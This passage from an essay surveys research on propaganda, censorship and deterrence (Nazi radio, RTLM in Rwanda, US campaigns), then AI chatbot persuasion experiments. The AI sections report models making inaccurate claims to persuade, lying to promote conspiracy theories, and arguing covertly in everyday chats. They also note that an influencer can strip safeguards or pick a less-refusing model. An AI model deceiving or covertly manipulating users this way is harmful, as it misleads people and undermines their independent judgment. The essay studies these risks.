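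Truthful information can also make a threat more effective. In an example that Kamenica takes from the economist Edward Lazear, the police want to stop speeding but can't patrol the whole road. Suppose ten officers each cover one mile of a 100-mile road, speeding is worth 10 to a driver on each mile, and the fine is 50. If the officers could be anywhere, the expected fine is 5 a mile and everyone speeds. If the police truthfully announce that all ten are somewhere in the first 50 miles, the expected fine there rises to 10 a mile, which is just enough to slow drivers down on that half of the road.

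### Gullible audiences and captured sources

The prosecutor could do far better if he were allowed to hide results and the judge didn't suspect it. Suppose he has a test that flags every guilty defendant and, at random, half of the innocent ones. One positive result raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to 46%, and a second raises it to 63%. He can repeat the test until he has two positives, which takes four attempts on average with an innocent defendant, and discard the negatives. If the judge doesn't suspect this, she will convict everybody, but if she realises that he would have found two positives in any case, she will learn nothing from them and acquit everybody.

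Real audiences often don't know how far the influencer controls the source. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a leader who may or may not control the central bank's reports, when the firms reading them can't tell. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor may have written the laboratory's report himself, in which case he always writes "guilty". If the chance of this is at most three in seven, he can still get 60 convictions by having the honest laboratory flag fewer innocent people. Above that, too many of the reports are fake and the judge stops convicting anyone. A source can therefore keep its full influence as the chance that it is captured rises, then lose all of it once that chance passes a threshold.

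Competition also limits the prosecutor. If a defence lawyer could commission a perfect test, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants, however the prosecutor designed his own test. An influencer who controls all the channels doesn't face such competition.

It is hard to measure how easily propaganda persuades real audiences because people choose what to listen to. Someone who tuned in to a Nazi speech may already have been a Nazi. The best evidence comes from places where geography partly determined who could hear a broadcast.

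### German radio before and after the Nazis took it over

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares how districts with good and poor radio reception voted. The researchers calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain. Transmitters tended to stand near big cities, so reception wasn't random, and the researchers adjusted for population, local economies and earlier votes.

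The content of German radio broadcasts changed twice, which is the best safeguard against mistaking existing differences between districts for an effect of radio. Until 1929 German radio avoided politics, and reception had no detectable connection with the Nazi vote in 1928. From 1929 the government used radio to defend the republic and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of radio. If districts with good reception had simply been more or less friendly to the Nazis, the estimated effect would not have changed direction each time the content did.

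The Nazis won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio they would have won 22.3%. In March 1933, after a five-week campaign in which Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times, the Nazis won 43.9%, and the estimate is that radio added about 2.9 percentage points. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings, but presumably not only where reception was good, so this repression probably doesn't explain the estimated effect of radio.

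Researchers often express such results as a persuasion rate, the share of a message's audience who change their behaviour because of it. Assuming four voters listened to each licensed radio, the rate was about 37% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 10% for the Nazis' in 1933. The 1933 rate may be lower because it is easier to put people off a party than to win them over to it, and because the campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom had radios. Adena and colleagues cite a rate of 12% for Fox News in the United States, from a 2007 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan. A respectable persuasion rate can still mean few votes if the audience is small. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican vote by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that carried it.

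Radio also affected how people treated Jews under the dictatorship. German cities where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, had 21% more deportations of Jews up to 1942 and 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many of the deportations followed denunciations by neighbours. Reception had no detectable effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which the Nazi party itself organised.

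These effects differed greatly between cities. Adena and colleagues used mid-fourteenth-century pogroms, during the Black Death, as a sign of old local antisemitism. The effects of radio were roughly three times the average in cities that had seen a pogrom. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, better reception was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The researchers argue that listeners who knew the message was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

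A massacre six centuries earlier is an indirect measure of what people thought in 1937, although other research had found a connection between the two. Propaganda also worked better where people already agreed with it when their views were measured by a more recent indicator, votes for a far-right party in 1924. On this measure, however, radio typically had no effect in the least receptive places, rather than a negative one. The evidence that propaganda needs a sympathetic audience is therefore stronger than the evidence that it backfires with an unsympathetic one.

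### One station in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias, joined by many civilians, murdered at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular radio station that hardliners had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the authorities would not punish the killers.

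In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages that had a clear radio signal with nearby ones where hills blocked it. He mapped reception in squares 90 metres across. Across 1,065 villages, he compared those in the same commune, a local district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitters. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people village courts later prosecuted, which was about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for individual violence.

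David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that full reception of the radio station RTLM in a village increased prosecutions for violence in the Rwandan genocide by 62 to 69% compared with no reception. Few villages had close to full reception, so the effect on the whole country was much smaller. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of the total, to the station. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence.

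Nearly three quarters of the effect on militia violence came from spillovers between villages. Militia violence was higher in a village when other villages within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM, whether or not the village itself could. Individual violence showed no such spillover. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so access to radio in general doesn't seem to explain the result.

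The estimate counts prosecutions, not killings. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, the station caused about 50,000 deaths.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus gives several reasons to doubt that radio drove the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The killing took place across the country, but RTLM's signal probably didn't reach all of it. Violence did not reliably start earliest where reception was likely to be best. Most of the killing took place before mid-May, and the most inflammatory broadcasts that survive came later. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most described being recruited face to face by officials, local leaders or groups of violent men.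 Straus concluded that radio had a real but marginal effect, mainly by encouraging a few hardliners and showing everyone else who was in charge.

This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's result than it first seems. If radio persuaded a few militia leaders, who then went from village to village recruiting others, the recruits would truthfully say that a person had brought them in. The estimate of 10% also leaves 90% of the participation to other causes. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), commenting on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, argued that an average effect of radio reception can't disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only in the context of wider violence. After the final paper came out, Straus still described the effects as "conditional and marginal" in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*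 (2019).

Another objection is that reception is a poor guide to who was listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that about a third of Rwandan households owned a radio, while the map shows only about a fifth of the population with reception. People may have carried radios to fields on higher ground or gathered where the signal was good. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model predicted violence less well without radio. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more violence 64.4% of the time with radio included and 64.5% without it.

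The prediction test is weaker than it looks, because a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence may add little to predictions about individual villages. Random errors in measuring who listened would also tend to hide an effect rather than create one. But errors that varied with the terrain could bias the estimate in either direction, and even the transmitters' relative power is disputed. Yanagizawa-Drott's data list the mountain transmitter as ten times as powerful as the one in the capital, but a radio technician testified at the international tribunal that the mountain one was weaker. It seems likely that RTLM increased the violence, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than its precision suggests.

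### Elections where both sides can speak

The effects are much smaller in American election campaigns. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Campaigns or researchers typically chose voters at random to contact by post, by phone or on the doorstep, and later compared them with voters they had not contacted. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

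Contact long before election day sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had some success in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. In general elections, the exceptions involved candidates with unusually unpopular positions and campaigns that had worked hard to find voters who would object to them. The result is firmest for direct contact, because few experiments tested television or online advertising. It also covers only whom people vote for, and other experiments have found that doorstep conversations can increase turnout.

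Most voters in a general election are far from undecided, and they have been hearing the other side's arguments for months. A leaflet in October gives them little that they haven't already heard or rejected. These campaigns also used fixed messages or short conversations, whereas a chatbot can now hold a long exchange with each voter.

Russia faced the same difficulty when it tried to influence the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) linked survey answers from nearly 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with more than 100 from national news media. One percent of users accounted for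 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing these posts and changes in people's attitudes or voting. The study was not an experiment. It also covered only Twitter, so it can't rule out an effect from Facebook or from the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which the news media reported at length. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge propaganda by the number of posts.

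### Propaganda that nobody believes

Haifeng Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, argues that government propaganda can work even when it's so crude that it's hard to imagine anyone believing it. Only a strong government has the resources to fill newspapers, classrooms and television with its slogans and make everyone sit through them. People who find the slogans ridiculous can still conclude that the government is strong enough to crush opposition. In the model of a single decision, such propaganda raises q, the person's estimate of the chance of punishment, without changing B, the value of what the government promises.

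Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew the government's messages better were not more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it was good at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent. The survey can't show that propaganda caused these differences, since students who expected trouble may have studied the messages more carefully. In later survey experiments, Huang found that heavy-handed propaganda could make people think worse of the regime while still discouraging protest. Some modern autocracies rely more on controlling information than on open terror, but on Huang's account propaganda can itself frighten people.

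Signalling probably played a part in the German and Rwandan cases too. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 58% of the people who joined the Nazi party in the first months after it took over broadcasting. Some of them had surely changed their minds, but others may have learned from the radio which party it was now wise to join. Signalling can't be the whole explanation, though, because better reception reduced denunciations in some places. That shouldn't have happened if people had only learned from the broadcasts that they could attack Jews without being punished.

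### Uncensored internet access in Beijing

A government that controls the media also has to worry about people finding other sources. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving some of them free software to get past China's internet censorship.

Access alone had almost no effect, because nearly half of the students who were offered the software never used it and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also temporarily gave some students quizzes with small rewards for answers they could find in the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned more about events that the government censored, trusted the government less, expected slower economic growth and were more likely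 to say that they planned to leave China.

The students hadn't thought the information worth looking for, but it affected them once they tried it, and they didn't dislike it. Censorship can therefore work even when people can get around it, as long as doing so takes some effort and they don't expect to gain much. The students also passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. Most of the measured changes were in beliefs and plans, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the students would do.

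### What separates large effects from small ones

Control of the channels seems to matter most. German radio hurt the Nazis while the government kept them off the air, then helped them once they controlled it and shut out everyone else. Neither side needed to control every channel, since Germany still had opposition newspapers in 1930. Rwanda had many newspapers, but few people in the countryside could read them. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the radio station RTLM had a weaker effect where more people had been to primary school, which fits with other news sources offering some protection. In an American general election, both sides can reach almost everyone, and their efforts largely cancel out.

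A media monopoly is not enough to make propaganda work if the audience disagrees with it. The same Nazi broadcasts increased denunciations in some cities and seem to have reduced them in others. Propaganda can also be pointless when the audience already agrees, as with the Republicans who saw most of the Russian posts. The best targets are people who are sympathetic but have not yet acted, such as a judge who is almost ready to convict.

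Social spread can multiply a small direct effect, but only if people will do the spreading. Rwanda's militias had leaders, vehicles and a reason to recruit in the next village. The students in Beijing had only their roommates to tell, and talking about censored news carried some risk.

Even where all three conditions favoured the influencer, the measured effects were limited to a few percentage points of the vote in Germany and perhaps a tenth of the perpetrators in Rwanda. But these studies compare places with better and worse radio reception, so they don't capture the effect of influences that reached both, such as schools, rallies and rumours. The full effect of living under a propaganda state could be much larger.

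Some of the effect of RTLM's broadcasts in Rwanda may have come from threats rather than persuasion. The station warned that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide.

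## Does AI make persuasion strong enough to steer a population?

No political campaign has enough staff for a long conversation with every voter, so campaigns have relied on advertisements, leaflets and short visits from volunteers. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can talk with millions of people at once and answer each person's objections. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how much these conversations change people's opinions and, more recently, their actions.

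Most of the experiments follow the same steps. Participants, usually paid survey-takers, rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with an AI instructed to move them in one direction, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. The result is a shift in points on the scale, which is different from a percentage-point effect on behaviour. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, the shift is 10 points, but they all still disagree with the statement and perhaps nobody acts differently.

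### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), compared 19 language models using 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by around 10 points. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same AI, depending on the model. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

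Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 extra points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the other person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. The method added much less to models that large companies had already refined.

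Giving the AI a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on details such as age and party, made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. Telling it to pack the conversation with facts and evidence helped more, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, such as restating an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. An influencer therefore doesn't need the biggest model or personal information about each target.

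The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model had to report his evidence honestly, which limited how many convictions he could win. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in nine minutes doesn't face that limit if its user can't check them.

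AI may also persuade people who know it is trying to. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that in experiments on belief in conspiracy theories, telling participants about the AI's persuasive aim did not detectably weaken its effect. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterargument did weaken it. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants saw its actual instructions, including one to hide its goal.

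A companion study in *Nature*, led by Hause Lin, used chatbots that argued for real candidates in three national elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that, for the American part, the researchers recruited 2,306 citizens before the 2024 presidential election and told them they would be talking to an AI. The median conversation took about six minutes. Chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points the other way. In Canada and Poland, supporters of rival candidates moved by up to 10 points.

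The researchers also asked people how they would vote if they had to vote that day. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched, as did one in 25 in the United States, according to senior author David Rand in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The news site PsyPost reports that roughly a third of the initial shift remained weeks later.

These effects are much larger than the average effect of zero that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found for campaign contact in American general elections. The chatbots may be more persuasive than leaflets and volunteers, but their audience had also agreed to listen for several minutes, unlike most people who answer the door to a canvasser. Rand also warned that people may not vote the way they say they intend to. The shifts could fade before election day, as persuasive effects did in Kalla and Broockman's review.

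### Debaters and canvassers

An influencer who already employs good human persuaders will want to know whether AI is better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

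| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in these comparisons had a better estimated score than the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders.

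Most of the lead seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so it seems to have won by supplying more material, not by arguing more cleverly. This advantage could shrink in spoken conversation, because people talk much faster than they type and an AI can't usefully speak faster than its listener can follow. Extra length may also stop helping beyond some point. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief halved the length of the AI's replies without making them detectably less persuasive, though the AI still made about 18 checkable claims per conversation.

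In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate money to Save the Children. But the canvassers had to type, which may have kept them from using the skills that make them effective in person.

### Opinions and actions

Nearly all of these results are about opinions, but an influencer usually wants people to act. Opinions can change without affecting actions, as with the woman whose belief in the vaccine rose only to 0.29. Conversely, someone who has supported nuclear disarmament for years but never signed a petition might sign one after a short conversation, without changing her mind.

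*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to get each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

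The conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are effects on behaviour, so they can be compared with the effects of a payment or a fine. Participants' willingness to let the organisation keep a donation, instead of switching it to another charity, also rose by 11.3 points in the first experiment. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, which researchers would usually call a small effect.

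The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, increasing it by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which would have made a correlation harder to detect.

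There is better evidence that opinions and actions change for different reasons. Versions of the AI that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more (with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they did not get more signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The AI got the most signatures when its instructions let it combine all the techniques, including getting people to plan exactly how they would act.

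Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. The model of a single decision would predict this, since supporters are already close to acting, whereas an opponent can become much less hostile and still not sign. AI's strongest measured effect on behaviour is therefore to mobilise people who already sympathise with a cause. That could matter a good deal in an election that depends on turnout, but less to a government trying to get a hostile population to comply.

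Signing also takes only a minute or two, and the researchers invited people to do it right after the conversation. Nobody has shown effects of this size on a demanding or repeated action. Hackenburg and colleagues mention vaccination and dieting as cases that still need testing.

### Promoting false beliefs

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, AI persuasion would tend to make the public better informed, whoever was using it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it, and allowed the AI to lie.

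In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively, with shifts of 11.9 points up and 12.9 down. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory, and said they contained more new information, which is to be expected when an AI can invent evidence.

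Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second conversation, in which an AI admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But this is weak evidence of what would happen outside an experiment, where an influencer has no reason to correct the false claims.

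Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. The chatbot's arguments against a theory had a large effect on what participants wrote, while its arguments for a theory had little. People who had become more inclined to believe a theory were apparently not ready to promote it, which is another case of opinions changing more than behaviour. This also suggests that false beliefs from a chatbot might not spread easily from person to person, unlike militia violence, which spread between Rwandan villages.

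The results also depended on the model and its instructions. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting theories by about two thirds, and a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused the task. But an influencer can choose a model that refuses less often, or remove the safeguards as the researchers did.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In all the experiments so far, participants had a conversation designed solely to persuade them. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as recipes, help with a spreadsheet or an explanation of the news, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to work its arguments into those conversations.

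Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open AI persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

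The open conversation was about as persuasive as in earlier experiments, so AI could change these people's minds about this policy. The hidden arguments therefore failed because of the way they reached people. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

The 0.034 reflects both how often the subject came up and how well the arguments worked when it did. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every week. The result might be different for a subject that users raise themselves, such as which product to buy or which candidate to vote for, because each of those conversations would give the chatbot a chance to persuade them. A chatbot could also bring up the subject unprompted, but users would be more likely to notice. A trial of this size can hardly distinguish an effect of 1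 percentage point from zero, but an effect that small would be enough to decide a close election if it carried over to votes.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The American congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI on a large scale. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the writer Karthik Tadepalli uses these elections to argue that AI persuasion works in studies but not in the real world. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost badly.

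The $187 million is an estimate by researchers at Wesleyan University who track political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that they identify AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and visibly artificial images. They miss ads that show no sign of AI, so their totals are minimums. By early September they had found 164 ads, with just under $80 million spent on them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that by the last weekend of the campaign, the count was close to 300 ads and spending was more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle.

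News outlets differ on what the 90% measures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives it as the Republican share of the ads, but NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives it as the Republican share of spending. The spending figure is more likely to be right, because the Wesleyan researchers found in October that Republicans had sponsored 81% of the ads, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

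Nearly all of this money went on showing people videos, one of which put Democratic politicians inside a Trojan horse. AI made the pictures, but viewers couldn't argue with them or ask questions. The ads therefore tested cheap video production, and provide little evidence about the conversations that were so persuasive in experiments. The election result doesn't measure the ads' effect either, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. Strategists and researchers thought many of the ads were too absurd to persuade anyone.

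Tadepalli also argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing that the polls missed, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against an enormous effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls go wrong for many reasons and would already have picked up the effect of ads that had been running for months.

A few campaigns did use AI to hold conversations by text message. CBS News reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, a rate of 1.7%. It also cites Marty Santalucia, a partner at a firm that trains AI agents for campaigns, who says that 10 to 20% of people who reply to such agents stay for an hour or more. His firm sent more than 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Tadepalli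 combines the 1.7% and the 10 to 20% as if both described the same campaign.

Neither source measured whether the conversations changed anyone's vote, so the texting campaigns show only how hard it is to start a conversation. Foreign governments' AI-assisted campaigns also struggled to reach real voters, and three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

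### How many people would act?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also sees attention as the main obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people to listen.

Suppose a campaign texts 10 million people about a petition. If 1.7% reply, as in West Virginia, 170,000 people talk to the AI. If each conversation raises the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, about 33,500 more people sign, or about a third of 1% of the people texted. With the 12.8-point effect from the first petition experiment, the number would be about 21,800.

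Several assumptions behind the 33,500 favour the persuader. The calculation treats everyone who replies as if they had the full seven-minute conversation, though some will send one angry message and leave. It also treats them as being as easy to persuade as people who were paid to take part. People who answer a campaign's texts may be its keenest supporters, many of whom would have signed anyway. The figure is for signing a petition, and getting someone to vote would presumably be harder. The calculation also assumes that no opponent is texting the same people, as one probably would in an American general election.

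Other assumptions lower the estimate. The calculation assumes that the text has no effect on the 98% who don't reply, even those who read it, that the campaign never contacts them again, and that people who sign don't persuade any friends. It also uses the average effect of all the strategies in the second experiment, although the best of them achieved 23.7 points. The true number could also be higher if supporters are more likely to reply, because supporters were the people the AI moved to act. It is hard to say which set of errors is larger, but even if the true number were three times as high, it would be about 1% of the people contacted.

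The reply rate matters more than any improvement to the AI. Switching from the average strategy to the best would add about 6,800 signatures, while raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 5% would add 65,000. This helps explain why AI has made persuasion cheaper, but not vastly cheaper. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

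An influencer could pay people to listen, as the researchers did, and as Chen and Yang did with quiz rewards in Beijing. If it cost $2 to get someone to talk to an AI for seven minutes, and the 19.7-point effect held, each extra signature would cost about $10. The people who accepted might be harder to persuade than the participants in the experiment, and openly paying people to hear a political argument would probably attract hostile attention. But it would solve the problem of getting people to listen, which made the texting campaigns fail.

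A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention. Suppose it has 10 million users and wants to change their answers to Kalla's policy question. If it openly invited them to a persuasive conversation and 1.7% accepted, a 21-point effect would change about 35,700 answers. Eight weeks of hidden arguments with a 1-point effect would change 100,000, because they would reach every user. The open invitation would change more answers only if more than about one user in 21 accepted.

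## What does coercion achieve, and what does it cost the coercer?

People can ignore a campaign's text messages without being penalised. Coercion threatens to penalise people who refuse, so it can work on targets who disagree with the demand and dislike whoever is making it. Criminologists use the term deterrence when a threat stops someone from doing something.

In the standard theory, the strength of a threat is qF, the chance of being caught (q) times the penalty (F). A fine of 50 imposed a quarter of the time is therefore as strong a threat as a fine of 25 imposed half the time, or a fine of 250 imposed one time in twenty. Someone who cares only about the average penalty should respond equally to all three. But the fine of 250 is by far the cheapest to enforce, because catching more people requires more inspectors, while raising a fine requires only a new law. If the theory were right,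 governments could control people cheaply with rare but severe punishments.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from decades of research on crime that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Offenders in Florida face far harsher courts once they turn 18, but offending did not detectably drop at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law was more effective. People with two serious convictions, who risked 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. But the cost of imprisoning those who did reoffend probably far exceeded the benefit.

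Putting more police on the streets reduces crime. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, rose less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls to the police by 6 to 13%. Nagin attributes most of this effect to officers deterring crime by being visible, rather than to the arrests they make.

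One likely explanation is that people who are arrested lose the respect of their family, friends and employers, whatever sentence they get. Suppose the harm to someone's reputation counts as 40 and the punishment as 10, and the chance of arrest is one in ten. The expected harm is then 5. Doubling the punishment raises it only to 6, whereas doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 10.

The penalty still has to be something people want to avoid. In another experiment that Nagin describes, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced even a short, imminent spell in jail. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to political coercion, since the studies cover crimes that most people condemn. A dissident's friends may admire her more after an arrest, which would remove much of the advantage of certain punishment over severe punishment.

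### A cheap threat with expensive support

A threat can cost far less than an incentive, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. For the 100 people whose sums are spread evenly from −50 to +50, paying everyone enough to act would cost 50 each, or 5,000 in total. A fine of 50 that was certain to follow refusal would also get everyone to act, so nobody would have to pay it. If checking on each person costs 5, the threat costs 500, a tenth as much as the incentive.

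But this assumes that the authorities could punish everyone who refused. Suppose they have the staff to punish only ten people. If everyone expects the others to obey, anyone who refuses alone will certainly be fined, so all 100 obey. But if people expect 36 others to refuse, each refuser's chance of a fine is only about 28%. The expected fine is then about 14, and about 36 people do refuse. The same staff and fine can therefore produce complete obedience or widespread defiance, depending on what people expect of each other.

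A coercer has a strong interest in making resistance look rare. Fear helps, because frightened people hide their views, but they also hide them from the coercer.

### What fear hides from rulers

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how a government that most people hate can look secure until just before it falls. The explanation rests on preference falsification, which means publicly stating views one does not hold because honesty is punished. In Kuran's model, a person sides with the opposition in public when

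O(S) + N(x) > G(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

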